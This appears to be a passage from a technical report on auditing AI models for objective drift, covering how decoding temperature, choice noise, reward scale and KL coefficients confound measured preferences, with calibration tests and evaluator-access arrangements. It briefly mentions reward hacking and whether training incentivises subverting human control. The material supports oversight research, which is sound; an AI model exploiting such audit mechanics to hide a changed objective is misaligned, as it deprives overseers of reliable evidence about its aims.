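The choice temperature τ is therefore T/κ. An auditor who doubles T doubles τ, but still does not know the value of τ, because κ is unknown. A value difference of 4 with κ = 0.5 gives the same logit gap as a value difference of 2 with κ = 1, so both cases produce the same choices at every T. Buchanan and Foster make this point about their own design, in which they kept T at 1 throughout.

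The gap between the logits for two tasks could shrink because the model has become less certain which task earns more points, even if it gives points the same weight as before. One could object that a fixed prompt gives fixed logits, so the only real noise is the random draw and any change in the logits must be a change in preference, but this counts uncertainty about the points as preference by definition.

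Training can change κ while the trade-offs between options stay the same. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same attitude to risk. They aimed for scales of 1, 2 and 4, and measured 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. At the same T, the third version responds about four times as steeply to value as the first. Two models run at T = 1 are therefore not necessarily equally noisy.

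### A known change in noise

An auditor cannot learn the level of noise from T, but can test the audit by using T to change the noise by a known factor. The auditor gives the full panel of probes twice on the same day, once at T = 0.5 and once at T = 1, with one-token answers and no top-p cut-off. Because the model and its values are the same both times, the audit should find that every log odds is half as large at T = 1 as at T = 0.5 and that no switching point has moved, apart from sampling error. If the audit reports objective drift more often than its stated false-alarm rate allows, it is faulty.

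This test can reveal several of the errors described earlier. For example, regressing the later log odds on noisy earlier ones would give a factor below 0.5. If an audit counted unusable replies as refusals of the assigned task, the task would seem to lose appeal as T rises, because unusable replies become more common.

In a one-token answer, the temperature T divides every contribution to the logits, including a preference for the side task and a tendency to choose the first option. Raising T therefore cannot reproduce noise that weakens the response to payoffs but leaves a bias at full strength, as in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. An audit that passes the test handles decoding noise correctly but may still misclassify other noise, such as confusion in a long session, as a change in values.

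The auditor should also check that the audit detects a change in values when there is one, for example by fine-tuning an open-weight model to create such a change. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama toward risk-aversion coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.0045 and recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456 from choices the model had not seen in training. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but such an interval extends only about 2 standard errors from the estimate, and the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors away. These errors are still tiny compared with the gap between the two targets, so a working audit should easily tell the models apart.

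### Reading the log odds directly

An auditor who can see the logits can get the log odds of a one-token answer from a single forward pass (one run of the model on the prompt). Log probabilities work equally well, because they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token. Some software may report log probabilities computed before the logits are divided by T, and some after. The auditor can check which by sending the same prompt at two temperatures.

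Estimating log odds of 2 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 238 sampled choices, while one forward pass gives the value with no sampling error. Access to the logits also makes high-stakes choices informative. At four times the original stakes, the three changed agents in the rescaling example had log odds of 5.5, 7 and 10. Telling them apart took thousands of sampled choices, but the logits would distinguish them immediately. The advice to favour low stakes therefore applies mainly to sampled choices.

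Exact log odds for one prompt still depend on its wording and the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove any constant preference for a position. They also counted how often a model favoured the same position in both orders, meaning that position decided the choice. Across seven open-weight models, this never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the models valued about equally. Correcting for position matters most in these near-equal pairs, because an auditor looks for switching points among them.

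### Estimates from twelve models

Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio the value

V = μ − (risk aversion) × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. Because V is in percentage points of return, κ is the number of logits per point. With a risk aversion of 0.005, raising the standard deviation from 10% to 20% costs as much as losing 1.5 points of return.

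For the open-weight models, they ran one forward pass per order on each of 680 pairs (fewer were usable for Llama 3.1 8B) and fitted a straight line to the logit gaps. For the proprietary models, they sampled 20 answers per order for each of 400 pairs, about 16,000 choices per model, and fitted a softmax curve.

| Model | Data | Scale κ (standard error) | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 1.482 (0.008) | 0.004 |
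| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.632 (0.006) | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.311 (0.004) | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.249 (0.006) | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.162 (0.002) | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.098 (0.004) | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Choices | 1.044 (0.192) | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | Choices | 0.488 (0.058) | 0.004 |
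| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Choices | 0.393 (0.006) | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | Choices | 0.381 (0.046) | 0.007 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Choices | 0.284 (0.006) | 0.005 |

All twelve models were risk-averse. The standard errors in the upper rows reflect only how far the logit gaps are from the fitted line, because logits have no sampling error. The standard errors in the lower rows also reflect random variation in the sampled answers.

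The scale is less stable than these small errors suggest. Buchanan and Foster had selected pairs to make the estimates precise, which favours large differences in return and risk. When they instead drew pairs at random for the seven open-weight models, κ rose in every model, by 7% to 47%, while risk aversion changed by at most 12%. This would happen if logit gaps grew less than proportionally with differences in value. An auditor who used different sets of pairs in two audits could therefore report a large change in noise in a model that had not changed. A more neutral phrasing also lowered κ for Qwen 3 8B from 0.311 to 0.186.

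### Experiments that vary T

If the decoding temperature T were the only source of noise, a model's fitted sensitivity would be proportional to 1/T. Sensitivity does not follow this prediction closely in any of the three studies that allow a comparison.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks: choosing which insurance claim to send for investigation, and choosing between gambles on urns whose contents were partly unknown. Each model did each task at five temperatures, making about 300 choices at each. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell in both tasks as temperature rose. The table compares the results of the urn task with two predictions.

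| T | Fitted sensitivity | If proportional to 1/T | With constant background noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | Infinite | 110 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 261 | 103 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 112 | 83 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 78 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The third column matches the estimate at T = 1.5 and fails at low temperatures. At T = 0.3, the 90% interval for the fitted value runs from 73 to 164, well short of 261. The last column assumes a second source of noise that T does not control. Independent sources of noise roughly add in squares, so the total is

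√(T² + N²)

where N is the background noise. Setting N to 0.8 and matching the estimate at T = 1.5 gives values inside all the intervals. Background noise is plausible because sensitivity was finite even at T = 0, where there is no random draw. The fitted model counts any departure from its own ranking of the options as noise, including steady preferences that it leaves out.

Helzner found no clear trend for Claude in either task. In the insurance task, the design could reliably detect only falls of about 36 units of sensitivity or more per unit of T. GPT-4o's fall in that task was about 25, so an equally large fall for Claude could have gone undetected. The urn task data do count against the exact relation, under which Claude's sensitivity should have fallen to a fifth of its value between T = 0.2 and T = 1. The estimates were 56 and 66.

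The models in this study first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on those assessments, and temperature applied to both stages. Helzner notes that the fall in GPT-4o's sensitivity could come from either stage.

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, used a problem with a correct answer. They told GPT-4o mini how many red and blue balls each of two boxes held, how likely each box was to be selected, and the colour of one ball drawn from the selected box. The model had to say which box it was. At each of three temperatures, it answered 400 versions of the problem 20 times. The probability of answering "left" was modelled as

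1 / (1 + exp(−2λv))

where v is the expected payoff of that answer, from −1 to 1, and λ is the inverse temperature. At T = 0 the answers were perfectly consistent with the correct probabilities, so the fitted λ was infinite. It was 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1, a fall of a third where the exact relation predicts a half. The appendix to Huang and colleagues gives coefficients twice as large, 26.49 and 17.86, with standard errors of 10.23 and 5.44. Half of 26.49 is within one standard error of 17.86, so an exact halving remains possible. The model also wrote out its calculations before answering, which is another reason not to expect the exact relation.

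T had almost no effect in the work of De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They showed a model a list of other agents' opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs", and asked which opinion it supported. Their fitted curve is equivalent to

log odds of the first opinion = 2g × (m + h)

where m is the first opinion's lead among the other agents, from −1 to 1, g is the strength of the pull toward the majority and h is the model's own bias. The switching point is m = −h. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 should leave h alone and cut g to a fifth. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, both parameters barely moved.

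De Marzo and colleagues present this as a sign that their results are robust, but they do not explain it. A possible reason is that every prompt gave the other agents new random names and listed them in a new random order. If one such list gives the first opinion a logit lead of 3, the model picks that opinion essentially always at T = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at T = 0.5, and the top-p setting of 0.95 removes the remaining 0.2%. If most lists produce a gap of this size in one direction or the other, how often the model picks each opinion overall depends on how many lists favour it, which T does not affect.

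A low T therefore does not guarantee consistent choices across prompts, and an auditor running a calibration test should repeat exactly the same prompts at both temperatures.

### When the model reasons before answering

Temperature (T) acts on every token, so it also adds noise to any reasoning that comes before the answer. Suppose a model first writes one word naming what matters, "points" or "interest", and then picks a task. At T = 1, the log odds of writing "points" are 1. The log odds of then choosing the assigned task are 1 after "points" and −4 after "interest", which is a strong preference for the side task.

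| T | Writes "points" | Assigned task after "points" | Assigned task after "interest" | Assigned task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.03% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 11.9% | 43.2% |

Raising T from 1 to 2 makes the side task the more common choice, even though the logits don't change. In the one-step softmax model, raising the temperature cannot move an option's share across 50%, so an audit based on that model would report objective drift.

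At a temperature of 2, sampling token by token gives a 43% probability of choosing the assigned task, because the software converts logits into probabilities separately at each step. Applying the same temperature to the four complete texts, each a reason followed by a choice, would give 46%. Halving the log odds between the two final choices would give 52%.

Real reasoning has many more steps. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being an unlikely alternative at T = 1, about 18% of replies contain at least one such token. At T = 1.5, assuming two candidates for each token, the chance per token rises to 1%, and 86% of replies contain at least one. Most of these tokens would be harmless, but some could change the conclusion.

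The calibration test therefore gives a clear pass or fail only for one-token answers. When the model reasons before answering, a shift in the overall shares may be a real effect of T. The auditor can still run the test to measure how much apparent drift a given change in T produces for that model.

Reasoning also removes much of the advantage of reading logits. The logits for the final answer depend on the reasoning the model wrote in that reply. In the example, they give log odds of 1 or −4, while the overall log odds are 0.16. The auditor therefore has to sample many replies and average the final probabilities. This still takes fewer replies than counting the final choices, about 40% as many for the same precision in the example at T = 1.

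Asking a model to reason before it chooses can change its apparent values as well as the noise in its choices. When Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning first, κ rose in all of them. The increase was from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.249 to 0.260 in Gemma 2. Risk aversion fell by more than 40% in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The bias toward one position grew in all four.

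### Which controls an auditor can use

Anyone running an open-weight model can set T freely and read every logit. For proprietary models, access depends on the provider. Buchanan and Foster report that in June 2026 Google's interface returned log probabilities for the first output token of the Gemini model they tested, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces returned none. They could set T for all five proprietary models they tested. In Helzner's study, Anthropic's interface allowed T no higher than 1, but GPT-4o ran at 1.5.

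These examples don't show how newer models that reason before answering behave, because Buchanan and Foster included only models that could answer in one token with fixed settings. The auditor should check the provider's documentation for the exact model version being tested, then confirm that the temperature setting works. If a one-token probe splits replies 73 to 27 between two answers at T = 1, it should split them 88 to 12 at T = 0.5. About 105 replies at each temperature are usually enough to detect the difference.

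If the provider does not let users set T, the auditor can still create a known change in noise from the answers alone. The method is to ask the same question twice in separate conversations and keep only the pairs of answers that agree. If the model picks A with probability p, both answers are A with probability p² and both are B with probability (1 − p)². Among agreeing pairs,

log odds of A over B = log(p² / (1 − p)²) = 2 × log(p / (1 − p))

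When the auditor asks each question twice and keeps only the pairs of answers that agree, the log odds are exactly twice those of a single answer. A share of 73% becomes 88%, and 39% of the pairs are discarded. The auditor can then treat the agreeing pairs as data from the earlier date and single answers as data from the later one. A sound audit should show that the temperature doubled and nothing else changed. Because the method works on final answers, it gives the exact factor even when the model reasons first. It tests the analysis but does not show how the model would behave if it became noisier.

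Without log probabilities, the auditor has to estimate log odds from repeated answers. Twenty answers to one prompt, the number Buchanan and Foster used, give a standard error of about 0.7 when the true log odds are 2. This estimate is too imprecise to judge a single probe, but it can be enough when the auditor fits one curve to hundreds of probes.

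## Reward scale and regularization strength in training

A model's output probabilities show how strongly it favours an option, but not how training produced that preference. The developer may have rewarded the option heavily, or used a smaller reward and let it change the model more. Two settings, the entropy coefficient α and the KL coefficient β, limit how much the reward shapes the model's choices. At the end of ideal training, behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the coefficient, so the ambiguity between reward and noise returns. Here, however, the developer knows the coefficient, having chosen it.

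### The two optimal policies

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each option, to earn more reward. With an entropy bonus, training maximises

expected reward + α × entropy of the policy

To find the best policy, suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from option B to option A. Expected reward changes by that amount times Q(A) − Q(B), where Q(a) is the value of option a including what may follow. Entropy changes by the same amount times log P(B) − log P(A). At the best policy the two effects cancel, so

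log odds of A over B = (Q(A) − Q(B)) / α

P(a) is therefore proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), which is the softmax rule with α as the choice temperature.

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty instead. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. It is the average of log(P/P_ref) over the trained model's own answers. Training maximises

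expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

and the same argument gives

log odds of A over B = (reference model's log odds) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

P(a) is now proportional to P_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β). The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model picks every option equally often.

In both formulas, multiplying the reward and the coefficient by the same number changes nothing. An agent trained with reward r and coefficient β behaves identically to one trained with 2r and 2β, if training reaches the optimum. Doubling the reward alone has the same effect as halving the coefficient.

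A large α pushes choices toward equal shares, while a large β pushes them toward the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log odds of choosing the assigned task are −1, and that task has a reward advantage of 3s in training, where s is the stakes multiplier. With β = 1, the trained model's log odds are 3s − 1. Doubling β changes them to 1.5s − 1, which moves the switching point from s = 1/3 to s = 2/3, just as doubling the temperature does in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues.

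### Reward scale in soft actor-critic

In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for training simulated robots with an entropy bonus. They left α out of most of their equations because dividing the reward by α has the same effect. To see how much the reward's scale matters, they trained a simulated four-legged robot with the reward multiplied by different amounts.

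With small rewards, the robot's actions stayed nearly random and it failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, but its actions then became almost deterministic, so it stopped exploring and settled on a poor solution. The best reward scale differed between tasks, and Haarnoja and colleagues found that it was the only setting they needed to tune.

The formula predicts the change in randomness but not the poor solution. The optimal policy for large rewards is nearly deterministic and close to the best one available, but training did not reach it. The reward scale can therefore affect what an agent learns to do as well as how consistently it does it. An observer may think that a robot that reliably does the wrong thing has a different goal.

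For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues had the trained robots take the average action instead of drawing one at random, which generally earned more reward. An auditor who saw only the evaluation runs could not infer α from the randomness of the robots' choices, because the choices would not be random.

### What a reference model adds

Rearranging the formula for the KL penalty gives

r(A) − r(B) = β × (trained model's log odds − reference model's log odds)

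An auditor who knows β and can read both models' probabilities can therefore calculate the reward difference. If the log odds are −1 in the reference model and 2 in the trained one, the reward difference is 3 for β = 1 and 1.5 for β = 0.5. Without β, the auditor learns only the reward difference divided by β.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same relation for a single answer. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that answer equals r/β minus a constant that depends on the prompt. The auditor can use this relation to compare two answers to one prompt, but not answers to different prompts. If a developer added 5 to the reward for every answer to one prompt, r/β and the constant would both rise by 5/β, and the logarithm would stay the same.

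A developer can also use the reference model to correct the common-factor test for repeated probes. In the table, a developer trains two versions from the same reference model, using the same rewards but doubling β for the second. The first three columns of numbers are log odds.

| Probe | Reference model | First version | Second version | Second divided by first | Ratio of changes from reference |
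|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task over side task | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Long report over short report | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Guessing over asking the user | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The log odds do not shrink by a common factor, and the preference reverses on the last probe. An auditor without the reference model would report that the objective had drifted. Subtracting the reference model's log odds shows that the second version moved half as far from the reference on every probe. Either β doubled or every reward difference halved, and the developer's records would show which.

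The reward calculated this way is the one for which the trained model would be optimal. It matches the developer's actual reward only if training reached the optimum. It also omits any preferences the model already had. If an earlier stage of training gave the model a preference for the side task, that preference appears in the reference model's log odds, not in r.

### Changing β after training

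Liu and colleagues use the formula to imitate training with a different β without retraining. At each token, their method combines the two models' logits:

λ × (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits)

For a one-token answer, the log odds become

(reference model's log odds) + λ × (change made by training)

This is the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/λ. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, a λ of 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 imitate weaker regularization. The method is only approximate for longer answers, which the software samples token by token.

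In one illustration, Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0, disapproved but offered a general overview at 1/6, and warned against it at 1. At 10 it also refused, but its text began to lose coherence. They found that the mixed models behaved much like models retrained with the corresponding β. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Averaging the models' weights avoids this but performs worse.

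Mixing has a different effect from raising the decoding temperature. For the model whose log odds went from −1 to 2 in training, doubling the decoding temperature halves the log odds from 2 to 1, so the model picks the assigned task 73% of the time. Setting λ to 0.5 halves only the change of 3, which gives log odds of 0.5, so the model picks the assigned task 62% of the time.

An auditor with both sets of logits can therefore test the audit's calibration by mixing them, which weakens what training added by a known factor and leaves the earlier preferences at full strength. Changing the decoding temperature cannot do this. An auditor who mistakes the weakened effect for a new aim would also misread a change in β. But the auditor cannot recover the original β by mixing, since λ = 0.5 has the same effect as halving the reward or doubling β.

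### Where the equivalence fails in practice

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model answer each prompt several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every reward also doubles the standard deviation, so the reward scale cancels. GRPO adds the KL penalty, weighted by β, separately, so changing β still affects training.

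The table shows the final share of the assigned task for a reference model with log odds of −1, when only the assigned task earns a reward. It assumes large groups and training that starts from the reference model and runs until the policy stops changing.

| Reward for the assigned task | β | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 73.1% | 50.0% |
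| 2 | 4 | 37.8% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 38.1% |

Without the division, doubling both numbers leaves the share at 50%. With it, doubling the reward does nothing, and doubling both has the same effect as doubling β alone. In the last column, the change in log odds from the reference model is

1 / (β × √(p(1 − p)))

where p is the final share. The size of the reward does not appear in this formula. An auditor who multiplied the change by β would estimate a reward of about 2 in every row, whether the true figure was 2 or 4.

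The division can also cancel the weight that a developer gives to a secondary reward, as Wang (2026) shows in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language models on household tasks in a text-based simulator. The models earned 10 points for completing a task and none for failing. They could also earn a small reward when their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate.

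Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and earn secondary rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. GRPO converts these rewards to scores ranging from −1.34 to 1.34, and the scores would be the same if the developer made the secondary reward ten times larger or smaller. If the last attempt succeeds instead, the scores of the three failures differ by less than 0.01. The secondary reward therefore determines the scores when every attempt fails but has little effect on them when one succeeds.

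Wang tested three weights for the secondary reward across a tenfold range and found no trend in the strength of the training signal. In each case, the model ended up making almost perfect predictions but completing at most 1% of its tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of models trained without the secondary reward. The division cancels the weight only while the secondary reward accounts for most of the variation within a group. If other small terms, such as penalties for invalid actions, vary about as much, the weight matters again.

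Other common training practices also break the equivalence:

- **Automatic tuning.** Some methods adjust α or β during training to hold the entropy or the KL divergence at a target. If the developer doubles the reward, the method doubles the coefficient in response. The target then determines how random the model is, and the initial coefficient has no lasting effect.
- **Clipping.** Developers sometimes cap rewards at a maximum. With β = 1, rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 add 0.4 to the log odds between two options. Doubling everything gives rewards of 1.6 and 0.8 with β = 2, but a cap of 1 reduces the first reward to 1. The gap is then 0.2, which adds only 0.1.
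- **Unfinished optimisation.** Doubling both the reward and β makes each step of plain gradient ascent twice as large. If the original run has covered half the distance to the optimum when it stops, the doubled run will have covered about three-quarters. In the example with log odds of −1 before training and 2 at the optimum, the shares would be 62% and 78%. Some optimisers largely avoid this problem by rescaling their steps.

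### Reference resets

Reference resets also test the theory, and more directly. In a reset, the developer pauses training and makes the current model the new reference. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to P_ref × exp(r/β). The second round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, giving P_ref × exp(2r/β). After i rounds, the result should match a single round with a coefficient of β/i.

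*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared resets with an ordinary KL penalty. The models learned to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards from a learned model of human preferences. A separate, more capable reward model served as the standard of true quality, and the table shows how often it scored a trained model's summary above a reference summary.

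| Model | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of lower coefficients for Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets. Their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, so this division cannot explain the gap.

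Their explanation is that resets lead training to regions where small changes to the model barely affect its reward, and that the learned reward is more accurate there. In one run, the learned reward became more accurate late in each round, after the reward itself had levelled off. However, resets had no advantage for the larger Qwen model, and in a second experiment on following instructions, they did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two.

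Resets also make it harder for an auditor to infer the reward difference. Suppose a developer trains a model in three rounds with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1, resetting the reference model to the latest model after each round. In theory, the log odds end up 3 higher than in the original model. An auditor who knows β but not about the resets would calculate a reward difference of 3. The auditor therefore also needs to know which reference model the developer used in each round.

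### When the difference matters

If increasing the reward and reducing regularization produce the same choice probabilities, the model currently behaves the same either way. The difference matters if the developer trains the model further or adds another reward.

Suppose a developer gives the assigned task a reward advantage of 1.5 and sets β to 1. The reference model has log odds of −1, so the trained model has log odds of 0.5 and picks the assigned task 62% of the time. The next version picks it 88% of the time. The developer may have doubled the reward advantage to 3 or halved β to 0.5. The table shows how often the model picks the assigned task after several further changes, each applied to the new version and followed by training to the optimum.

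| Next step | If the developer had doubled the reward | If the developer had halved β |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Add a reward of 1 for the side task | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Set β to 1 and keep the reward | 88.1% | 62.2% |
| Train only on a reward of 1 for the side task, with β = 1 and the current model as reference | 73.1% | 73.1% |

In the second row, the new reward has twice the effect on the model with the smaller β. The model would split its choices evenly, but a developer who assumed that the reward had doubled would expect it to still clearly favour the assigned task. In the third row, restoring β to its earlier value undoes the improvement in one case but not in the other.

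The last row shows no difference because the new training depends on the past only through the current model's probabilities. The history matters only if the old reward or the old coefficient is still used. An evaluator assessing a developer's plans for the next version needs to separate the two, but an operator who will never retrain the model has no practical need to do so.

### What access to training allows

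An evaluator inside a company can replace some of the assumptions behind a black-box audit with records or experiments:

| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Reward functions, coefficients and training code | Check whether the developer changed the reward or the regularization, and whether the method normalises or clips rewards |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different stages) and their output probabilities | Subtract the reference model's preferences, find when a change appeared, and mix logits to imitate a different β |
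| Computing power to retrain | Change one factor, keep the rest the same, and measure the effect on a fixed set of probes |

An evaluator can learn from records what the developer changed, but not whether that change caused the behaviour. If β and the training data both changed between two versions, the evaluator would need to retrain with only one of them changed. Retraining from a late checkpoint would take less compute than repeating the full run, but it would miss any effect of the change on earlier training.

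The evaluator should also repeat the original run without changing anything. Training can turn out differently by chance, so a difference between the original and a single retrained model would not be enough to show that β was responsible. Haarnoja and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points, and the results of a version without the entropy bonus varied widely between runs. In one of Wang's set-ups, which used the predictions as an additional training task instead of a reward, two of three runs collapsed and the third produced the study's best result with genuine predictions.

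### What outside evaluators can see

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside evaluators access that could support part of this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It describes training information as too commercially sensitive to publish in full and offers evaluators deep access instead. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks sufficient access must include information about how it trained its models.

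CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see model architecture. The analyses described here need probabilities, rewards and coefficients but not the design of the network, so that restriction would not prevent them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models as they are trained. Such access could plausibly include coefficients and checkpoints, but it is less clear that it includes permission and computing power to retrain a model.

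OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor could use checkpoints to compare a trained model with its reference model, if the reference model is included and the assessor can read output probabilities. Source code may show how the training method treats the reward scale, though developers often store coefficients in separate configuration files.

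The agreements differ in scope. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and includes sampling from relevant checkpoints, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research receives selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and computing power for independent testing. That computing power would be enough to run probes on many checkpoints, but retraining a model takes far more.

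One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. This question is the closest match to the distinction between reward and regularization because answering it requires examining what training rewarded.

METR had proposed in October that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's narrower terms, which let the company withhold information from Apollo Research to protect its intellectual property. That information could include reward functions and coefficients such as β. If OpenAI withheld β but provided the checkpoints and their probabilities,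 Apollo Research could calculate the ratio of reward to β, but not the reward itself.
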